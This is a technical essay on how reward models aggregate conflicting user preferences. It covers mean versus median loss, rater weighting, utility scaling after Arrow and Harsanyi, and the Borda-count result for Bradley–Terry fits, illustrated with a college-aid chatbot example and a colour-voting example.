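For one person's noisy ratings, squared error is smallest when the model predicts the mean, and absolute error is smallest when it predicts the median. The same is true across users, so the choice of error measure determines which users' preferences the model fits best.

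The median of users' values for an answer is the score that minimizes average absolute error, and the mean is the score that minimizes average squared error. Raising a model's score slightly reduces the absolute error for every user whose value is above it and increases the error by the same amount for every user whose value is below it. The average therefore falls until half the users are on each side, however far their values are from the score. With squared error, each user's influence on the score is proportional to that distance. The median and mean coincide when users' values are spread symmetrically but usually differ when they are skewed. If there are two groups of unequal size, each with a single shared value, the median is the majority's value.

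*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs that information.

| | Include the aid information | Omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 80% of users | 0.5 | 0.6 |
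| Value to 20% of users | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score from the mean model | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Score from the median model | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The mean model includes the information and the median model omits it. On both options, the mean model is off by 0.1 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, which gives an average absolute disagreement of 0.16 and an average squared disagreement of 0.04. The median model is right for the majority and off by 0.5 for the minority, which gives an average absolute disagreement of 0.10 and an average squared disagreement of 0.05. The median model therefore has the lower average absolute disagreement, while the mean model has the lower average squared disagreement.

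Average utility is 0.6 if the chatbot includes the information and 0.5 if it doesn't. Out of every 100 users, leaving it out gives 80 people 0.1 more utility each and 20 people 0.9 less each, a net loss of 10. So an evaluator who wants the highest average utility should use squared error here. The mean model includes the information whenever more than 10% of users need it, while the median model includes it only when more than half do.

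A low squared error doesn't guarantee the right choice. A model that scored the options 0.54 and 0.55 would have an average squared disagreement of 0.043, close to the floor of 0.04, but would choose to omit the information.

The mean also has weaknesses. It gives weight to how strongly people feel, which makes sense only if a difference of 0.1 means the same thing for different people. It also rewards exaggeration. If the majority reported 0 for including the information and 1 for omitting it, the means would become 0.20 and 0.82, and the mean model would omit it. The same exaggeration would change the median model's scores to 0 and 1 but not its decision, which already goes the majority's way. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who prove that least-squares regression on users' ratings converges to the mean, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.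 A bounded scale limits this danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, 2% of users can't move the mean by more than 0.02, though even that is enough to decide the outcome if everyone else is nearly indifferent.

All of this assumes that users give ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Comparisons would show that 80% of users prefer to omit the information, but not how much it matters to the other 20%.

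### Whose judgements count, and how much

Averaging over users requires choosing weights. The obvious choice is to count each user equally. Pooling all the ratings in a dataset counts each rating equally, which gives more influence to people who rate more often. A third option is to count each group equally, whatever its size. The table gives the mean under each weighting for the aid example. In the second row, high-income users rate ten times as often as low-income users.

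| Equal weight for each | Include | Omit |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rating | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Group | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The decision flips once the high-income users rate more than 2.25 times as often as the others, well before the ratio reaches ten to one.

Giving each group equal weight protects small groups, but the result depends on how the evaluator divides users into groups. If the evaluator split the majority into two age groups with identical opinions, the means would change from 0.75 and 0.35 to 0.67 and 0.43.

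In real datasets, these weights can be very uneven. According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in HH, an average of about 1,500 each. The published data don't show who made which comparison, so other researchers can't reweight them by person. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses part of HUMAINE, a dataset of votes between chatbots. In that part, the four ethnic groups cast 14,266, 4,134, 3,359 and 1,392 votes. Counting each vote equally gives the largest group 62% of the influence and the smallest 6%.

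The people in a dataset may also differ from the people who will use the system. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends borrowing from survey research by defining the target population and then recruiting to quotas for each part of it. Afterwards, the evaluator can apply a statistical correction called post-stratification. If low-income students make up 20% of users but only 5% of raters, the evaluator estimates their mean separately from everyone else's, then gives theirs a weight of 20% and the other 80%.

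*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 chat models. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then picked the better one or called a tie. The statistical model gives each chat model a general skill level and adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The published ranking averages these adjustments, weighted by census shares.

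Post-stratification can't correct for a group with no raters, or for a characteristic that nobody recorded. If the few low-income students who volunteer are unusually well informed about grants, giving them more weight also increases the influence of that extra knowledge on the average. A census describes a country's residents, who may differ a lot from a chatbot's users.

A representative sample of people isn't enough if the answers they judge are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between prepared answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive end of the range and matched only 41% of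 people's preference scores. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional answer. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

This matters for measuring disagreement as well as for training. Ordinary model answers rarely include the choices on which users differ most, so an evaluation made up of those answers underestimates the variance among users.

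### How much groups differ

Petrova and colleagues found that age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank among the 28 models by 2.8 places on average. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, since many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in skill could move them several places.

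Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. (These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they aren't percentages of the five-point scale.)

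Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, but this includes cases where the scores were as close as 4 and 5. The answers also came from a model without safety training, which the researchers chose because it would produce problematic answers. Disagreement about everyday answers is probably milder.

People in the same group also disagreed with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation in preferences within each of the five countries they studied.

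This limits how much a developer can gain by building a separate model for each group. The variance among users splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between group means + average variance within groups.

Separate models can remove only the first part. In the aid example, everyone in a group has the same values, so two models would remove all the disagreement. If the members of each group disagreed as much as those Ali and colleagues studied, much of the disagreement would remain.

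### Averages that hide a group

The median model's average absolute disagreement is 0.10 because its disagreement is 0 for 80% of users and 0.5 for the other 20%. A model that is off by 0.1 for every user has the same average. To distinguish the two models, an evaluator has to report the disagreement for each group, or at least its spread across users.

Averaging signed scores can hide even more, because opposite errors cancel. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred answers with gender and occupational ones. The overall bias score hid both tendencies.

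*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models with many demographic groups. For each survey question, Elle converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and compared these with the share of a group that chose each answer. The result is an alignment score from 0 to 1. With all PRISM respondents treated as one group, the score ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the reward model.

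The order of the groups was more stable across reward models. On questions from American opinion surveys, groups that ranked low for one reward model tended to rank low for the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.3 among ethnic groups. The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Because the models tend to rank the same groups low, switching to another reward model helps a badly served group less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

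Elle's score measures a reward model's distance from the average of a group's opinions. If a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the alignment is perfect, even though every member prefers one answer to the other. A reward model that scores all answers nearly the same would therefore look well aligned with any divided group. A good score shows that a model reflects the range of opinion in a group, but not that the group's members would be happy with what the model rewards.

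### Training on one annotator's choice

In most preference datasets, each pair of answers has a single label from a single person. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well a reward model trained on such labels predicts the share of users who would prefer each answer. They took 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three annotators to guess how ten people would divide between the two answers. They used the average guess in place of the true share and compared it with the probability predicted by a widely downloaded reward model.

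| Type of prompt | Pairs | Average absolute difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 106 | 0.263 | 0.572 |
| One valid answer | 44 | 0.163 | 0.802 |

The reward model was considerably worse on questions of taste, such as which season is best. An average error of 0.263 is about the same as predicting that 86% of people will prefer an answer when 60% do.

Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that relying on single annotators causes this. One label per pair can be enough in principle. If the annotators are a random sample of users, log loss is smallest when the model predicts the true share of users who prefer each response, and the model can learn from similar pairs with different labels that opinion is divided. But there may be too few similar pairs, and a large network can fit each label too confidently. The experiment can't show whether single annotation is the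 cause, because it has no comparison model trained on several people's labels per pair. It also tests only one reward model, and three people's guesses are a rough substitute for a poll.

As a remedy, the researchers had the language model Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times. They used the judgements to set a margin, from 0 for a five–five split to 1 for a unanimous verdict, and trained the reward model to separate the two scores by more when the margin was larger. The average difference fell from 0.263 to 0.234 for prompts with several valid answers and from 0.163 to 0.158 for the rest. The improvement is modest, and ten samples from one language model are a doubtful substitute for ten people, since Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences vary far more than the answers of 21 models.

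This study compares the model's prediction with the share of all users who prefer an answer, so it too measures distance to an average. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A. A model that predicts 70% is perfect by this measure. Measured against each user's choice, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, its average absolute error is 0.42, while a model that predicts 100% has an error of 0.30. Absolute error is again lowest at the median, which here is 1, so it rewards ignoring the minority. The average squared error is 0.21 for the 70% prediction and 0.30 for the 100% prediction, so squared error favours the 70% prediction.

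When a pair has several ratings, developers must decide how to process them before training. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the same ratings processed in different ways, and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with the majority vote. But there were about three ratings per answer, so keeping them all also meant more training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

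### Disagreement as a property of a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment across a whole population, which can include people, companies and AI systems, instead of measuring one model against its users. In the simplest version, misalignment is the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. It also depends on the problem area, since the same two parties can agree in one area and disagree in another.

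For each pair of members, an evaluator sets a conflict value c from 0 to 1, and each member has a weight w for how much they care about the area. The misalignment in that area is the average over all pairs of

c × √(w₁w₂).

If everyone cares fully and a large population divides evenly among k mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four.

One of their examples has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants cheap convenience, which hardly conflicts with the other two parties' goals. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, while the recommender's objective is to maximise the value of the basket. The researchers chose conflict values and weights for illustration, which give a misalignment of 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods. The overall score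 is the mean, 0.26.

Splitting the score by problem area is useful because the overall 0.26 hides how badly household shopping goes. Averaging over pairs also hides how much the customer and the recommender disagree about household goods. Their conflict is 0.9 and their weights are 0.6 and 1, so their pair alone scores 0.70.

The score also depends on how many agents of each type are in the population. Kierans and colleagues note that one can add agents of any type and recalculate it. With 98 identical customers instead of one, nearly all pairs consist of two customers, who have no conflict with each other, so misalignment for household goods drops from 0.42 to 0.02. Yet each customer conflicts with the recommender as much as before. To measure how well the recommender serves its users, an evaluator would have to average only over pairs of the recommender and a customer, which gives 0.70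 regardless of the number of customers.

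## Can different users' scores be put on one scale?

In the college-aid example, including the information had the higher average score, 0.60 to 0.50. Omitting it would lower each low-income student's score by 0.9 and raise each high-income user's by only 0.1. Comparing these numbers assumes that 0.1 means the same amount to both groups. Their preferences can't establish this, because they determine each user's utility only up to a separate scale and shift. Multiplying every high-income user's values by 3 changes none of their choices, but the averages become 1.40 for including the information and 1.46 for omitting it. The decision flips at any multiplier above 2.25. It flipped at the same ratio when high-income users rated more often, because a larger unit has the same effect on the average as a larger weight.

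Rescaling utility after averaging across users is harmless. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which takes average utility as the target for RLHF, shows that, for linear utilities, multiplying the average by a positive number doesn't change the set of policies available as the KL penalty varies. Rescaling only some users' utilities before averaging does cause problems.

### Arrow, Harsanyi and Sen

One response is to use only rankings, which need no units. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, starts from the well-known problem that majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

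Arrow proved that the problem is general. In its usual modern form, his theorem applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. Suppose such a rule ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, and its order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Then the rule must make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

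Arrow assumed that utility isn't measurable in any sense relevant to welfare. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when the rule takes each person's utility as a number, as long as each person's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a more positive result by considering gambles. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the social ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Social value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

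W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple proof that uses a slightly stronger assumption about unanimity. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. Now compare two coin flips:

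- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both flips, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so society must rank the flips equally. Set the social value of two coconuts at 0 and of two bananas at 1, and let x be the social value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry. The first flip is worth x/2. Let w be the social value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the social value of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is worth aw, and giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry is worth sv, so the second flip is worth (aw + sv)/2. Since the two flips have equal value, x = aw + sv.

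The proof explains why the utilities have to be added, but it requires only that the weights w and v sum to 1. A society that sets w at 0.9 and v at 0.1 meets every assumption. Harsanyi says in a note to his 1955 paper that even ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which treats two outcomes as equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying this principle requires already being able to tell when two people are equally well off.

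Sen also objected that utilities derived from gambles needn't measure amounts of well-being. Suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two such people each have five units of well-being, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, their total utility is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Adding these utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off, which a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being wouldn't accept.

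The kind of comparability needed depends on the rule for combining users' scores. The dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) follows Sen in separating comparisons of levels (who is better off) from comparisons of differences (who gains more). Averaging requires only comparisons of differences, while choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels. In the aid example, both rules favour including the information. Subtracting 0.6 from every high-income user's values lowers the average for both options by 0.48, so averaging still favours including it. But the high-income users become the worst off if the chatbot includes the information, so the worst-off rule switches to omitting it. A third rule, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities, requires a meaningful zero point for each person but no common unit, because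 doubling one person's utilities doubles every product without changing their order.

If differences on each person's utility scale are meaningful, being able to compare levels between people also makes differences comparable. Two pairs of matching readings are enough to convert between two thermometers with unknown scales. Similarly, two situations that are each equally good for both people are enough to set a common unit. Most proposed scales work by choosing two such points.

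### Giving everyone the same range

Range scaling sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1:

(h(x) − min h) / (max h − min h).

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds the scores across people. Dhillon and Mertens proved in 1999 that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over gambles, single out this rule. Treating the rescaled scores as measures of how strongly people feel means assuming that the gap between best and worst is equally large for everyone.

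In the aid example, range scaling turns the high-income users' 0.5 and 0.6 into 0 and 1, and the low-income students' 1.0 and 0.1 into 1 and 0. The averages become 0.20 for including the information and 0.80 for omitting it. The choice reverses because range scaling with two options is majority rule. Everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so an option's average is the share of those users who prefer it.

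If the chatbot has a third option, refusing to help, that is worth 0 to everyone, the high-income users' range now runs from 0 to 0.6. Their scaled values become 0.83 for including the information and 1 for omitting it, while the students' become 1 and 0.1. Including the information now wins by 0.87 to 0.82. Adding the refusal reverses the result even though nobody wants it and nobody has changed their mind about the other two options. Range scaling therefore avoids Arrow's conclusion by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so whoever writes the list of options can influence the outcome.

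### Giving everyone the same variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed a different scale for moral uncertainty, where a person unsure which moral theory is right has to weigh theories whose values are in different units. They subtract each theory's mean score across the options and divide by the standard deviation, which they argue gives every theory equal influence. An evaluator can rescale each user's scores in the same way.

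Scaling by range and scaling by variance give different results when users' values are spread differently between their lowest and highest. On four options, suppose one user's range-scaled values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another's are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.35, so the first user has more influence on most comparisons. Equalising the variance corrects this. A Borda count, which gives options points from the bottom of each voter's ranking up, also gives every voter's points the same variance if all voters rank all the options without ties.

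Variance scaling depends on how many options of each kind are on the list. Suppose the list contains the refusal, the answer that omits the information, and ten wordings of the answer that includes it. The extra wordings don't affect range scaling. They reverse the decision under variance scaling, because they shrink the variance of the high-income users' values by a larger proportion than the variance of the students' values.

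| Scale and options | Average for including | Average for omitting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.60 | 0.50 | Include |
| Range, two options | 0.20 | 0.80 | Omit |
| Range, with a refusal | 0.87 | 0.82 | Include |
| Variance, two options | −0.60 | 0.60 | Omit |
| Variance, with a refusal | 0.69 | 0.59 | Include |
| Variance, with a refusal and ten wordings | 0.28 | 0.33 | Omit |

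An evaluator can reduce this problem by fixing a broad distribution of prompts and answers in advance and calculating each user's range or variance over all of it. Adding one option then has little effect on the variance, though a single extreme answer can still stretch the range. If both groups use the full scale from 0 to 1 across all prompts, range scaling leaves the original aid values unchanged and preserves the information in them. This assumes that users care equally about the whole collection of questions, which is more believable than assuming that they care equally about each one.

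Some simpler ways of scaling fail even for a single person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) learns rewards that differ between users and compares several ways of scaling them in a simulated maze. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean gave badly biased estimates. A mean can be close to zero or negative. If someone values two options at −0.3 and 0.1, the mean is −0.1, and dividing by it gives 3 and −1, which reverses their preference.

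### Money, time and the smallest noticeable difference

A shared anchor measures every user's preferences in a unit from outside the list of options, such as money. An evaluator could ask how much each user would pay to get the answer they prefer. Suppose 80 high-income users would each pay $2 to avoid reading about the grant, and 20 students could each afford to pay only $5 to learn about it. The high-income users would pay $160 in total and the students $100, so the chatbot would omit the information. The students' bids are low partly because they have little money, which is also why they need the grant.

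Economists once argued that a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and that progressive taxes therefore raise total utility. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts Lionel Robbins's reply that this argument compares utilities between people and so involves an ethical judgement. Treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone also involves an ethical judgement. Nicholas Kaldor tried to avoid such comparisons with his compensation principle, which prefers a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. But Arrow notes that this test can rank option x above option y and also y above x.

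Strength of preference can also be measured in time, which is distributed more equally than money. Health economists use a time trade-off, which values a state of health at 1/n if living n years in it is as good as living one year in good health. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this assumes well-being adds up over time, which rules out diminishing returns to a longer life. For a chatbot, one could ask how many minutes a user would wait for the better answer. Comparing people with either measure also requires assuming that a healthy year or a spare minute is worth the same to each of them.

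In the nineteenth century, Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses this unit to defend comparing utility between people. If each noticeable step counts equally, a person who perceives finer differences is counted as gaining more from the same improvement. It is hard to say whether that person really benefits more or is just better at telling sensations apart.

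### Do ratings or random choices reveal intensity?

Two annotators who give an answer the same score from 0 to 100 may not feel equally strongly about it, because people use the scale differently. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, describes raters who compress the scale, stretch it or start from a different baseline. The usual remedy is partial pooling, which estimates an adjustment for each rater and pulls it towards the group average when that rater has given few ratings.

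Correcting for reporting style can also remove real differences in intensity. The high-income users' ratings of 0.5 and 0.6 might come from people who hardly care, or from people who care a lot but avoid the ends of the scale. Rescaling the ratings to correct for the second case would exaggerate the preferences of people who hardly care. A rater's answers to other questions help distinguish these cases. Someone who often uses the whole scale but gives 0.5 and 0.6 here probably has a mild preference.

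With comparisons, how consistently a person chooses seems to carry similar information, because the Bradley–Terry model fits larger differences in value to more consistent choices. Its unit is the difference at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time, which is similar to Edgeworth's noticeable step. But a careful person with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. Carefulness (β) can be estimated separately if all annotators share the same values, as in the method of Shejole and colleagues. If each user has their own h, choices determine only β times the difference in value.

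| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income students (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in value | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| β | 30 | 2 |
| Frequency of picking the preferred answer | 95% | 86% |
| Fitted difference in value | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Here the high-income users choose very carefully and the students are in a hurry. Averaging the fitted differences gives 2.4 in favour of omitting the information (0.8 × 3.0) and 0.36 against (0.2 × 1.8), so the high-income users prevail because they choose more carefully, even though the students feel more strongly. If both groups had a β of 2, the figures would be 0.16 and 0.36, and the information would stay in. The average favours omitting it once the high-income users' β is more than 2.25 times the students'.

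*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the time an annotator takes to choose can help show how strong their preference is, which the choice alone doesn't. People often decide faster when one option is much better. But some people read more slowly than others, so response times would also need a baseline for each person.

### For and against comparing people

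People compare utilities all the time, as when someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy it most, an example from Harsanyi's 2008 entry. He argues that the value a person gets from a situation depends on the situation and on that person's psychological traits, according to laws that are the same for everyone. A comparison is then an estimate of how these laws apply to two people. The estimate can be badly wrong, especially for people of very different backgrounds, but it is still meaningful. In his 1955 paper, he adds that if two people show no observable difference, assuming that one is more easily satisfied than the other goes against inductive logic, which is a reason to start from equal units.

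Harsanyi also compared this with decisions under uncertainty. Someone who bets consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities to events, even without an objective basis for them. Similarly, someone whose social choices satisfy his assumptions acts as if they had compared people's utilities. A developer who refuses to compare utilities and takes a majority vote in the aid example still makes the choice that would be right if the difference in value between the options were equally large for everyone.

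The objection is that acting as if a comparison were true is no evidence that it is. The weights may describe only the person who made the social ranking, and Robbins argued that choosing them is an ethical judgement, which economics can't supply. Even Harsanyi thought that an observer who doesn't enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art might have no way to tell whether people who claim to enjoy it greatly really do. The choice between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user seems closer to this case than to the concert ticket. A developer may have good evidence that missing a grant matters more to a student than an extra paragraph matters to someone else, but is unlikely to have comparable evidence about faith.

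So comparisons seem defensible for ordinary gains and losses, as long as the developer states the unit. The developer can also work out how wrong the unit would have to be to change the decision. In the aid example, it would have to understate the majority's feelings, relative to the minority's, by a factor of more than 2.25. If the students stood to lose 0.5 instead of 0.9, a factor of 1.25 would be enough. Few people would claim to know the relative strength of two groups' feelings that precisely.

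## What does a model learn from the pooled comparisons of many users?

Most developers pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula, without ever putting users' values on a common scale. This still combines the users' preferences, by a rule that few developers chose deliberately. In the aid example, the rule can favour either including or omitting the information, depending on how carefully users choose and which other answers they compare.

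### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the model. In pooled data, the most obvious example is who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat several other problems as hidden context too. An annotator may know something the model doesn't, such as the date. Some annotators may have judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A person's random errors are also included, since they depend on a passing state of mind that nobody records.

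If the context is hidden, the data can show only p(a, b), the share of comparisons between a and b in which people pick a. Only the low-income 20% want the aid information included, so if nobody makes mistakes, p(include, omit) is 0.2.

Hidden context can arise even when everyone agrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats the questions put to a model as the voters. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones must use one style of reasoning for both. Suppose checking every step makes answers slightly worse on 80% of questions, because they are longer, but much better on the other 20%. Comparisons would then go against checking four times out of five, just as they go against the aid information. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is one reason RLHF has improved reasoning less than instruction following.

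### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of an option is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options:

B(a) = average of p(a, c) over all other options c.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, because without one an option that always wins would get an infinite score.

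The proof starts from the fact that, at the lowest point of the loss, changing any one score slightly makes no difference. Leaving out the penalty, this first-order condition is

Σ σ(f(a) − f(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where σ is the logistic function and both sums run over all other options c. For each option, then, the average win rate that the model predicts equals the observed one. Now add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if a also competed against itself. The left side becomes S(f(a)), where

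S(t) = Σ σ(t − f(c)) over all options c.

S is the same function for every option and always increases with t. The right side is B(a) times the number of other options, plus ½. So a higher Borda count requires a higher score. The penalty only adds another increasing term to S.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition, which Bradley and Terry later rediscovered, back to Zermelo. They also extend the theorem to pairs that aren't drawn uniformly, where the Borda count weights each rival by how often it appears in the data. If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the resulting ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

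### Percentiles instead of values

For one person who makes no mistakes, an option's Borda count is its percentile, the share of the other options that the person ranks below it. The Borda count for a population is the average of these percentiles over users, so it differs from average utility only because each user's utility is converted to a percentile before averaging.

This conversion to percentiles compresses strong preferences. If a user's values follow a normal distribution, going from an average option to one that is one standard deviation better raises the percentile from 50 to 84. Going from two to three standard deviations above average raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9, although the gain in value is the same.

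The Borda count partly reflects how strongly users prefer one option to another, because it depends on how many other options they rank between the two. Suppose users also compare four general answers, each worth 0.3 to everyone. Low-income students rank these between including the aid information (1.0) and omitting it (0.1), while high-income users rank them below both. Including the information now has a Borda count of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84, against 0.80 for omitting it, so the model recommends including it, which also has the higher average utility. With three general answers the two options would tie, and with fewer the model would omit the information.

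Random errors also carry information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose everyone in the two-option case chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with the same carefulness β. At β = 2, 53% of pooled choices favour including the information, because the high-income users hardly care and split almost evenly, while most students pick what they need. At β = 10, only 42% favour including it. The majority changes at a β of about 5. More careful annotators can therefore make the learned model worse, as measured by average utility.

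### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order of options matches the order of their average utilities if hidden context acts like identical noise. This means that each user's value for an option equals the option's average value plus a random deviation, and that the deviations are independent across options and follow the same distribution. The proof also requires that small differences between deviations be possible, which is true of both normal and uniform noise.

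Assuming that deviations are independent and identically distributed may be reasonable for careless slips, but it describes disagreement poorly. In the aid example, the deviations for including the information are −0.1 for most users and +0.4 for the rest, and the deviations for omitting it are +0.1 and −0.4. The two distributions differ, and the deviations are not independent, since users who especially value the information also especially dislike its absence.

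One might expect the method to be safe whenever majorities favour the option with the higher average. The paper has a counterexample.

| Option | Value to 60% of users | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, in line with the averages. The model still ranks B first, because B beats C by 90% to 10%, while A beats B and C by only 60% to 40% each.

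### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses two populations in which option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option b is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, averaging 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, averaging −1. Exactly half the users prefer b in both populations, so even unlimited comparisons from the two look identical. Any method must therefore give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

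Random errors in users' choices don't remove the difficulty. Suppose 60% of users prefer b to a by 1, 40% prefer a to b by 1.71, and all of them choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. The pooled choices split evenly, but a has the higher average by about 0.08. Swapping the labels gives another even split, with b ahead on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that pooled choices don't always determine which option has the higher average. The result holds for every continuous model of noisy choice, as long as there are at least two options and two types of user.

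Asking annotators to rank three or more responses, instead of choosing between two, may help identify hidden types among them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that these types can't be identified from pairwise choices, and that identifying them requires such rankings.

### The colour example

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Borda rule with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour.

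| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. If green is removed, blue beats red by three points to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from such a population, fitted a reward model and trained the language model with PPO. The trained model answered red nearly every time when it could choose from three colours, but blue when it could choose only between red and blue.

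An evaluator could detect the problem by comparing the reward model's predictions with the data for each pair. The best Bradley–Terry fit to these five people's choices predicts that 58% of them prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. One set of scores can't reproduce all three choice probabilities, so the fit matches the average win rates but not the results for individual pairs.

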